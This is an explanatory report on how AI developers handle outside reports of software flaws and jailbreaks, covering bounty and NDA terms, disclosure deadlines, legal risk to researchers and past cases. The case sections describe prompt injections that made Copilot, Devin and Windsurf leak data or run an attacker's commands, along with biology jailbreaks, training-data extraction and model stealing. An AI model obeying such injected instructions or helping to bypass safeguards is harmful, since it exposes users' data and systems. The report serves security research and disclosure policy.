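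Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs only to flaws in software it distributes to users, not to flaws on its own servers. If a researcher finds that ChatGPT's servers leak conversations and OpenAI fixes the problem, the flaw will probably never appear in the public CVE catalogue. The public may then learn about it only if OpenAI publishes an account or lets the researcher publish one.

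OpenAI put jailbreaks out of scope in its 2024 brief and directed people to a feedback form instead, but it promised safe harbor for model-behavior research that followed its policy. Anthropic does not explicitly promise safe harbor for jailbreak research in its 2026 bounty policy.

### OpenAI's safety and biology bounties

The safety bounty that OpenAI announced on 25 March 2026 covers abuse and safety problems that may not count as security flaws. The announcement doesn't include a publication rule. OpenAI also warns that it may move reports between its safety and security programs. A researcher should therefore read both programs' terms before submitting a report, and ask which terms apply if OpenAI moves it.

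According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, the program had rewarded only six reports, and the recent average payout was $250, the minimum. That could mean that OpenAI's products have few such problems, that few people look for them, or that OpenAI judges reports strictly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why.

OpenAI runs private, time-limited bounties for biology jailbreaks. The GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards on all five test questions. It was open for about three months to applicants with experience in security, biosecurity or testing AI models for weaknesses.

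OpenAI required participants to sign an NDA, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". "Findings" is the broadest term because it includes a researcher's conclusions as well as material that could help an attacker. A researcher would need OpenAI's express consent even to report that the safeguards had failed.

Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission, and that people outside the program had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One was interested in the work but called the NDA "a lot to ask". These comments are too few to show how many capable researchers stay away. But the complaint about rejections is serious, because a participant who earns nothing is bound by the same NDA as one who wins the full reward.

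### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google relies on the feedback tools in its products, and it warns users of its legal complaint form that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". SpaceXAI provides only an email address. Meta excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model content from its disclosure program.

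None of these routes lets the researcher agree on a publication date with the vendor. Pressing a feedback button doesn't commit her to an embargo, so she is freer to publish than a participant in the biology bounties. But the vendor doesn't promise a fix, and she may have no legal protection.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of known risks could help people who later sue them for negligence. Companies do have this incentive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of one ignoring a report for this reason, and an unanswered email could just as easily be due to an understaffed safety team.

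Microsoft is working with Anthropic, Amazon, Google and others on the jailbreak severity scale. A shared scale would help these companies rank reports consistently, but it wouldn't determine where a researcher should send a jailbreak found in a Microsoft product or when she could publish it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, examined AI developers' disclosure arrangements and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 index of their safety practices. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades also cover how the companies test their models, so Google DeepMind's C+ doesn't mean that its channel for reporting jailbreaks is as good as Anthropic's.

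The table lists the terms for reports that outsiders send to the companies. The second column gives the date of each version.

| Channel | Version | What it takes | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: bug bounty | 7 May 2026 | Software flaws | After written confirmation; no deadline |
| Anthropic: model safety bounty | May 2026 | Universal biology jailbreaks | Only with express consent, even after a fix; NDA |
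| Anthropic: public form | January 2026 | Universal biology jailbreaks | No rule stated |
| Anthropic: Cyber Jailbreak program | August 2026, as described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Once timing is coordinated; no NDA |
| OpenAI: security bounty | July 2024 | Software flaws | After authorization, with a 90-day target |
| OpenAI: CVE policy | 20 November 2025 | Software flaws | After a fix or mitigation, on a coordinated timeline |
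| OpenAI: safety bounty | 25 March 2026 | AI abuse and safety risks, except jailbreaks | No rule in the announcement |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 biology bounty | 2026 | Universal biology jailbreaks | Only with express consent; NDA |
| Google: product feedback tools | August 2026 | Harmful output, including from jailbreaks | No process for agreeing on a date |
| SpaceXAI: safety email address | August 2026 | Model flaws | No process for agreeing on a date |
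| Meta: disclosure program | August 2026 | Excludes jailbreaks | No process for jailbreaks |

### When OpenAI and Anthropic are the researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic also use their models to find flaws in other people's software. Under their outbound policies, which cover these findings, the companies have more freedom to publish than they give people who report flaws to them.

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025), the company usually publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or an open-source project's maintainers, and it doesn't commit to strict timelines. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". It may also do so to protect the public interest, or because it disagrees with the vendor about severity or patching. OpenAI decides whether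 any of these conditions applies, so a vendor can't block publication indefinitely just by refusing consent.

OpenAI also states that it generally won't take part in others' bug bounty programs. It gives no reason, but by staying out it avoids the kind of consent clause it includes in its own bounty.

Anthropic uses deadlines instead. In the early December 2026 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic confirms that its 90-day deadline will change in January 2027 to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. It aims to publish when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever is first, but it generally withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

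Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw to a vendor on 4 January 2027. Without a patch, Anthropic would aim to publish on 3 February, or 17 February with an extension. If the vendor released a patch on 20 January, Anthropic could announce the flaw that day and would normally publish the full details on 19 February.

This is less rigid than Project Zero's rule, because Anthropic can adjust the dates for complex fixes or for flaws that affect many projects. It has also missed its own deadlines. When it announced the new periods, it acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would start publishing them in January.

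EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and that 629 of the flaws, about 12%, had confirmed patches. Some of the others may be recent or have patches that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The totals also change as Anthropic checks its records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that three totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates.

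OpenAI and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about disclosure timing from the rapid improvement in their models. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its models to find more complex flaws that would require closer collaboration and more time to fix. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a long embargo no longer keeps the flaw secret. Anthropic also expects models to speed up the fixes.

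A recent case involving PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, supports both views. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security company Calif found one serious PHP flaw with an OpenAI model, and that another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Anthropic worries about this kind of rediscovery. But the response took two months, longer than Anthropic's new standard period.

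In October 2026, OpenAI used the experience to propose a five-stage plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software. The maintainers and their partners first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Selected organizations that need time to protect others then get early notice, followed by governments and a wider group of companies. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it. The maintainers make the final decision on who gets early access. OpenAI left the length of the embargo open and asked researchers, maintainers and operators for their views.

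Anthropic has also relaxed confidentiality for partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models for defensive security work. In May 2026 it told them they could generally share their findings at their discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners had asked for the original confidentiality terms.

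### Does the kind of flaw explain the different rules?

Anthropic's outbound policy generally excludes reports from outside researchers. Researchers can therefore tell which policy applies to them, but the exclusion doesn't justify giving other companies a 30-day deadline and Anthropic none.

For ordinary software flaws, the kind of flaw explains very little of the difference between Anthropic's terms for people who report flaws to it and its terms for flaws it finds in other companies' software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on users' computers, much like the software in which Anthropic finds flaws. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for one group of Claude Code flaws and would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. Researchers who reported one had no date for the fix and needed written confirmation before they could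 discuss it. From January 2027, if Anthropic finds a comparable flaw in a competitor's tool, it will normally aim to publish within 45 days, or 59 with an extension.

Its argument about rediscovery applies to Claude Code as well, since other companies' models can search that tool for flaws too.

Anthropic has a better case for requiring consent to publish when the flaw is on its own servers. Users can't patch those servers, so publishing before the fix would give them little to act on. But Anthropic can fix a server for everyone at once, which should make a 30-day deadline easier to meet. It could also reasonably object that outsiders' reports are less reliable than its own, which a human researcher normally checks before they go out, but it could solve this by applying a deadline only to reports it has confirmed.

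OpenAI is more consistent, because it prefers vendor consent both when it reports flaws and when it receives reports. But OpenAI may publish without consent if a vendor is unresponsive or careless, and neither its 2024 brief nor its 2025 policy gives researchers the same option when OpenAI is the vendor. OpenAI also states that its policy for reporting flaws to other vendors creates no contract, whereas researchers on Bugcrowd accept binding terms.

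Anthropic considers jailbreaks generally harder to fix than software flaws and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. A 30-day deadline could therefore expire before a fix exists, and publishing the method would then help attackers more than users. This is a strong argument for a longer embargo on jailbreaks that yield help with biological weapons, and for keeping the prompts and answers private permanently. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks that combine simple, public techniques, since others are likely to find those anyway.

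It doesn't explain why participants in Anthropic's biology bounty need permission to mention a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic lets volunteers publish cyber jailbreaks once they have coordinated the timing, and it could let its paid researchers publish a general account, without the prompts and answers, on the same terms.

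## What legal risk does publishing without consent carry?

A researcher who hasn't signed an agreement or accepted the rules of a bounty or disclosure program generally doesn't need the vendor's consent to publish a flaw. The main laws on hacking and copyright restrict how she tests a product much more than what she writes about it afterward, so a vendor usually needs a contract to stop publication. The exceptions differ between countries, so anyone who expects a dispute should see a lawyer before publishing.

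| Source of the obligation | Restricts testing? | Restricts publication? | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA or platform contract | Often | Yes | The vendor, sometimes the platform |
| Product's terms of service | Yes | Rarely | The vendor |
| Computer-misuse law | Yes | Rarely | Prosecutors; in the US, the vendor too |
| Copyright law on circumvention | Yes | Mainly if she releases a tool | Prosecutors and the vendor |

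A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account and describes the result on her blog probably violates the product's terms of service by testing it, but probably not by publishing.

### Contracts, and the Cisco case

Contracts carry the greatest risk because a vendor can enforce a promise of silence even if the testing was lawful and the fix came out long ago. The vendor can sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication. A researcher may be bound without signing anything, since some bug-bounty platforms treat opening an account or starting a test as acceptance of their terms. An emailed promise to keep an embargo may also be binding, especially if the vendor gave something in return.

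A researcher's legal risk also depends on her employer's contracts. In July 2005, Michael Lynn of the security firm Internet Security Systems planned to show the Black Hat conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used. The two companies withdrew the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway.

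Cisco and Lynn's former employer sued him and the conference the same day, alleging copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract. The next day Lynn settled and accepted a permanent court order not to present the material again. No court decided whether the claims were sound.

An NDA can't block every disclosure. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a company doesn't necessarily break the law by selling a model that can be jailbroken, so the Act helps only some researchers.

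### When someone who signed nothing must stay silent

A duty of confidence can also arise from how a researcher got her information. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in a chip that lets a car recognize its key. They planned to publish at a conference in August 2013 and notified the chip's maker about nine months earlier. Volkswagen, which used the chip in its cars, asked the High Court in London to stop them from publishing.

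The researchers had no contract with Volkswagen. But they had worked out the chip's secret algorithm from a program sold online, and the judge thought the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. On 25 June 2013 he granted a temporary injunction for breach of confidence. He accepted that academic freedom mattered but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The researchers had refused to publish without the algorithm. Their paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

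An AI researcher who bases an article on leaked internal documents could face the same claim. A researcher who only questions a public chatbot is in a much stronger position because the vendor itself supplied the answers.

Some material is illegal for anyone to publish, such as model-generated sexual images of children. Privacy law may also prevent a researcher from publishing other people's data. A few countries directly regulate when flaws may be disclosed. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, people may not publish a flaw before the vendor offers a fix, unless they first consult the vendor and report to the authorities.

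### Terms of service

Anyone who uses a hosted AI model accepts the vendor's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

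These terms mainly restrict testing, but publishing reveals the testing to the vendor. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him twice and added a threat of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts and finished the project.

A vendor can suspend a researcher's account with little effort and without going to court, which can end other work that depends on it. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often choose models they can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, because they can test them on their own computers without risking an account.

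Vendors can also sue for breach of their terms, though they would usually have to show the losses it caused. OpenAI made a related argument after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

### US computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorized access. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his access, because people do that only when they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them, whatever their motive.

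A researcher who types a jailbreak into her own chatbot account probably stays within the part of the system that is open to her, even though the terms forbid the request. She probably goes beyond that part if she uses the jailbreak to open another customer's files. But the Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits without a technical barrier.

Opening a new account after a ban is riskier, because the vendor can argue that the researcher no longer has any authorization. In 2016, before *Van Buren*, a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop.

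In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must aim to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results primarily to improve the security or safety of the kind of product tested or its users. Breaking an access rule in a website's terms is not by itself enough for a charge. Prosecutors have to consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA.

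The department gives extortion as an example of bad faith. A researcher who tells the vendor she will publish in 90 days is setting an ordinary disclosure deadline. If she offers to stay silent for money, she loses the policy's protection and may commit a separate crime.

The DOJ's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not affect civil claims (Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*), so a vendor can still sue. The policy may also leave out some AI research, such as a test of whether a hiring model discriminates against women, because it may not count as security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

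The department has moved its 2022 announcement to an archive site, but that alone doesn't mean it has withdrawn the policy. The 2022 wording may matter less than newer guidance. In August, disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) told readers to watch for federal operating procedures due on 11 October, because courts might adopt any definition of "authorized" access in them. Researchers should check those procedures and the current Justice Manual, which contains the charging policy.

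### The Boston subway talk

The CFAA is poorly suited to stopping publication, as Boston's transit authority found in 2008. Three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in its fare cards at the DEF CON conference on 10 August. The authority sued on 8 August, arguing that the talk itself would violate the Act by passing on information that people could use to damage its computers. On 9 August a judge issued a ten-day restraining order, and the students canceled the talk.

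On 19 August a second judge refused to extend the order. He thought the relevant part of the Act covered sending harmful code or commands to a computer, and a talk to an audience probably didn't count. The authority later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

The lawsuit also failed to keep the information secret, because conference attendees already had the slides and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings. But it did stop the talk, even though the claim probably wouldn't have won, because the order lasted until after the conference. A researcher can reduce this risk by resolving any dispute well before a talk.

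### US copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. AI researchers asked for another to cover tests for bias and other harmful output. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, supported an AI exemption.

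The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the request, and no AI exemption was included in the final rule, the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). But the reasons for the refusal mostly favored the researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office found that their methods probably didn't violate section 1201 in the first place:

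- **Jailbreak prompts.** The system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt. A model's safeguards also don't control access in the way a password does, because countless other prompts get through.
- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials, and most federal trial courts that have considered the question don't treat this as circumvention. Breaking into the login system would be different.
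- **Rate limits.** A researcher who spaces out her requests to stay under a usage limit is complying with the limit.

The office concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms was holding the research back. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite these findings. The findings protect researchers less than an exemption would, because a court could disagree with them and the Copyright Office relied on what it called a limited record. The center also warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

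Section 1201 restricts publication mainly through a separate ban on distributing circumvention tools. The temporary exemptions don't lift this ban, which could cover code that unlocks encrypted software. If using a jailbreak prompt isn't circumvention, an article about the prompt shouldn't count as a circumvention tool.

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intended to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will review again. The security research exemption should therefore continue. The first comments on new and expanded exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

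### European law

The EU has no general rule that requires a researcher to get the vendor's consent to publish. NIS2, its 2022 directive on network security, requires each member state to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator must contact the affected companies, negotiate disclosure timetables and help people who report flaws. Researchers can report anonymously. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline.

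NIS2 doesn't give researchers immunity. Its preamble encourages governments to address researchers' exposure to criminal and civil liability, but each country decides whether and how to do so. Belgium protects researchers who meet a set of conditions, including not publishing without the consent of the national cybersecurity center. The government, rather than the vendor, gives this consent. A researcher who publishes without it risks losing protection for her testing. Latvia was still consulting on a legal safe harbor for researchers in August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*.

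Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they don't make the flaw public.

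A researcher's report doesn't start these deadlines unless there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw maliciously. The researcher doesn't have to report anything under the Act, but may do so voluntarily.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a CVD policy and publish information about the flaws they fix, though they may delay publication briefly if it would put users at risk. A vendor covered by the Act will then find it harder to justify asking a researcher to stay silent indefinitely about a fixed flaw. The Act probably covers an AI coding tool that runs on a user's computer, but it may not cover a chatbot available only as a website. It's also unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a vulnerability under the Act.

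### What safe harbor clauses promise

A company's safe harbor clause can reduce some of these risks. A full version authorizes the research under anti-hacking law, waives claims over circumvention, suspends conflicting terms of service and recognizes that the researcher acted in good faith. Bugcrowd marks programs that offer less as "partial", so a safe harbor badge alone doesn't guarantee all these protections.

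A safe harbor clause binds only the company that offers it. Suppose a bank promises safe harbor for tests of its chatbot, which runs on an outside developer's model. The bank can't authorize tests of the developer's systems, and the developer could still close the researcher's account. Neither company can stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, though the bank's authorization would help the researcher's defense.

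Many safe harbors cover only traditional security flaws, which leaves out most jailbreaks. On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research to try to fill this gap. It covers tests of a model's behavior, including attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to HackerOne's guide *Safe Harbor*. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but vendors have to opt in to the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off.

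A vendor that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. The vendor also exempts them from terms that would interfere with the research and, if someone else sues them, will confirm on request that they acted in good faith. The statement's definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's because it includes work on "unintended" outcomes, but it may not cover withholding a finding until the vendor pays.

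A vendor could adopt the statement and still refuse to accept jailbreak reports, because adopting it doesn't expand a program's scope. But the statement's promise covers research on any AI system the vendor owns or controls, so a researcher may have legal protection even if her jailbreak earns no reward. The statement doesn't directly address this situation, so it is safer for her to ask the vendor first.

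HackerOne recommends that vendors neither decide alone what counts as good faith nor withdraw protection retroactively. The short statement that vendors adopt includes neither safeguard and doesn't mention publication. If a researcher tests within the rules but publishes without the consent her contract requires, the vendor could probably still sue her for breach of contract.

### The 2024 proposal and what vendors adopted

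In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two separate promises. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would agree not to sue good-faith researchers, including those who test for jailbreaks, bias or other forbidden output. Under a technical safe harbor, they would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any they had wrongly suspended. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

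Under the proposal, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. The company could not have sole discretion over who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important condition. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves.

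Companies might object that attackers would pose as researchers. The proposal offers two ways to tell them apart. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Or companies could review suspensions afterward through a transparent appeals process. Appeals are easier for companies to accept because the companies keep control of access, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting.

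AI companies have been slow to adopt safe harbors for outside researchers. OpenAI added model vulnerability research and academic safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, though the paper found the scope somewhat ambiguous. Nearly a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. HackerOne's 2026 statement gives companies standard wording to adopt, but the launch announcement named no company that had done so.

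The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to protecting publication. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, protect user data and avoid endangering the public.

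The disclosure procedure must not let a company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk. That exception could cover many of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

The code is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 and OpenAI's disclosure policy of November 2025 contain no 30-day limit. Omitting it doesn't necessarily breach the code, because the code protects only evaluators the company has selected, and they may receive separate terms. A researcher whom either company selects under the code should ask to have the limit written into any NDA before signing.

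## What happened when researchers published flaws in AI products?

Some researchers have published flaws in AI products with the vendor's help, others after a fixed deadline, and others after months without a reply. In most of the documented cases, the vendor neither gave nor refused permission. The researcher reported the flaw, waited, and then chose a publication date. OpenAI gave the clearest approval on record, for work published in 2024, but it covered an experiment and not the paper about it.

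### OpenAI approves an experiment

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could copy the last layer of some commercial language models by sending them queries. Doing this to two of OpenAI's smaller models cost less than $20.

The team notified the providers of every service it knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies of the paper to others that might be. OpenAI approved the copying before it began and helped check the results, and the team then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, the team withheld the sizes of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, but it published the sizes of three older models that OpenAI was retiring. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder, and the team reports working with the affected companies to put defenses in place before publication.

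OpenAI's cooperation made the paper more reliable, because the company could confirm that the measurements were right. But the team tried to copy parts of only five commercial models, all OpenAI's, because it couldn't get advance permission for any others.

Few outsiders could expect the same treatment. Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The arrangement also did not bind anyone else, and another team found the same flaw at about the same time.

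### Microsoft takes months to fix EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. It let an outsider steal a user's private data by sending them an email, even if the user never clicked on anything. The startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

Microsoft tried to fix the Copilot flaw in April but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Aim published its research on 11 June, the day Microsoft released its advisory.

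Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Neither account mentions a deadline or a request for Microsoft's consent. Aim chose to wait until the fix was complete, so Microsoft largely controlled the publication date anyway. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Copilot customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft still gave the flaw a CVE number, which OpenAI generally wouldn't do under its current policy for a flaw on its own servers.

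The wait was less helpful to users of other products. Gruss thought other companies' AI agents might have similar weaknesses, and Aim hoped publication would make their vendors "wake up". A vendor that relied on public information learned of the problem only in June. Aim was offering its clients temporary protection for other agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the risk.

### ChatGPT's training data and a 90-day deadline

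In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including real contact details. They gave OpenAI a deadline.

According to the team's post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behavior on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. The team understood what it meant on 31 July, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and discussed the details with the company. The team published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. The researchers call 90 days a standard period and don't mention asking for OpenAI's consent.

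When 404 Media tested the published method for its article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused the request. OpenAI had apparently blocked the method, but the researchers had already warned that this would be only a partial fix. They saw the flaw as the model's tendency to memorize its training data, which someone could exploit with very different prompts.

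*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, supports that warning. It describes two attacks, while the 2023 paper described one. The second attack doesn't prove that OpenAI's patch failed, but it shows that the first prompt wasn't the only way to extract training data. If a disclosure program allows publication "after a fix", the vendor and the researcher may therefore disagree about whether blocking one prompt counts.

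Keeping the report private also gave OpenAI only limited secrecy. In early August, before OpenAI received the report, several people outside the team noticed the same odd behavior, though they didn't realize that ChatGPT was reproducing training data.

### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a series about flaws in AI products on his blog, Embrace The Red. Most of the products were coding agents, which write and run software for their users. The series' *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, most of which describe how a prompt injection could make a product leak data or run an attacker's commands.

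Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them all to the vendors. Many vendors fixed the problems quickly, some within days, as he wrote in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering. One aim of the series was to draw attention to unresponsive vendors to encourage "accountability and timely action", according to its website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

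One of these vendors was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. On 6 April 2025, Rehberger reported a flaw that let an attacker take control of Devin, and Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later. He then asked about the fix and coordinating disclosure. According to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he still had no answer more than 120 days after his report, so he published on 6 August.

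Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), last updated that January, encouraged researchers to report flaws by email. In a later version, Cognition promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and to fix confirmed flaws as quickly as possible, but the steps it lists after a report include no deadline. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report in April, which was easier than fixing the flaw. If Rehberger had needed the company's consent to publish, its silence would have kept the flaw private indefinitely.

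Rehberger had a similar experience with Windsurf, an AI code editor that an attacker could use to steal secrets from a programmer's computer. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* that he reported several flaws on 30 May 2025, and that Windsurf acknowledged them a few days later but then answered no further questions. He noted that the company had recently lost its chief executive and other core staff, which may explain the silence.

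Rehberger said he had waited three months. His post was the 21st in a nearly daily series, so it probably appeared around 21 August, about twelve weeks after his report. Because the flaws were still unfixed, he left out the prompts and some technical details. Windsurf then contacted him to say it would work on fixes, but gave no date.

The security firm Tenable (2025) had meanwhile found what appears to be one of the same weaknesses. It wrote to Windsurf on 15 July, about six weeks after Rehberger did, and again on 23 July. Tenable also reported that no fix was available but, unlike Rehberger, it published steps for reproducing the attack. Leaving those steps out of Rehberger's post could therefore protect users only until someone else published them.

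In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the series and found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors hadn't fixed within 90 or 120 days. He thought most of these flaws couldn't be fixed without making the product much less useful. For example, letting an agent browse the web and run commands without asking makes it both convenient and dangerous. This could explain why a vendor would refuse to fix a flaw, but not why it would stop answering email.

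Researchers were still finding similar problems in 2026. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes a gap Ayush Paul found in the protections that stop Anthropic's Claude from sending private data to outsiders. In April 2026, OX Security published an advisory on several AI products, including Windsurf. According to PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*, Windsurf was the only AI code editor in the advisory that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user. That flaw was different from the ones Rehberger reported, so it doesn't show whether Windsurf kept its promise to him.

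### Reports that got little or no reply

Suppliers were responding poorly to reports of flaws in language systems before ChatGPT existed. Nicholas Boucher and his colleagues found that characters invisible to people could make commercial language systems misread a text. The flaw affected almost all large tools of this kind, according to *Talking Trojan*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The team told four suppliers of language systems about the flaw before publishing. It also told 19 suppliers of software development tools about a related trick that hides malicious changes in program code, as another post on the blog explains.

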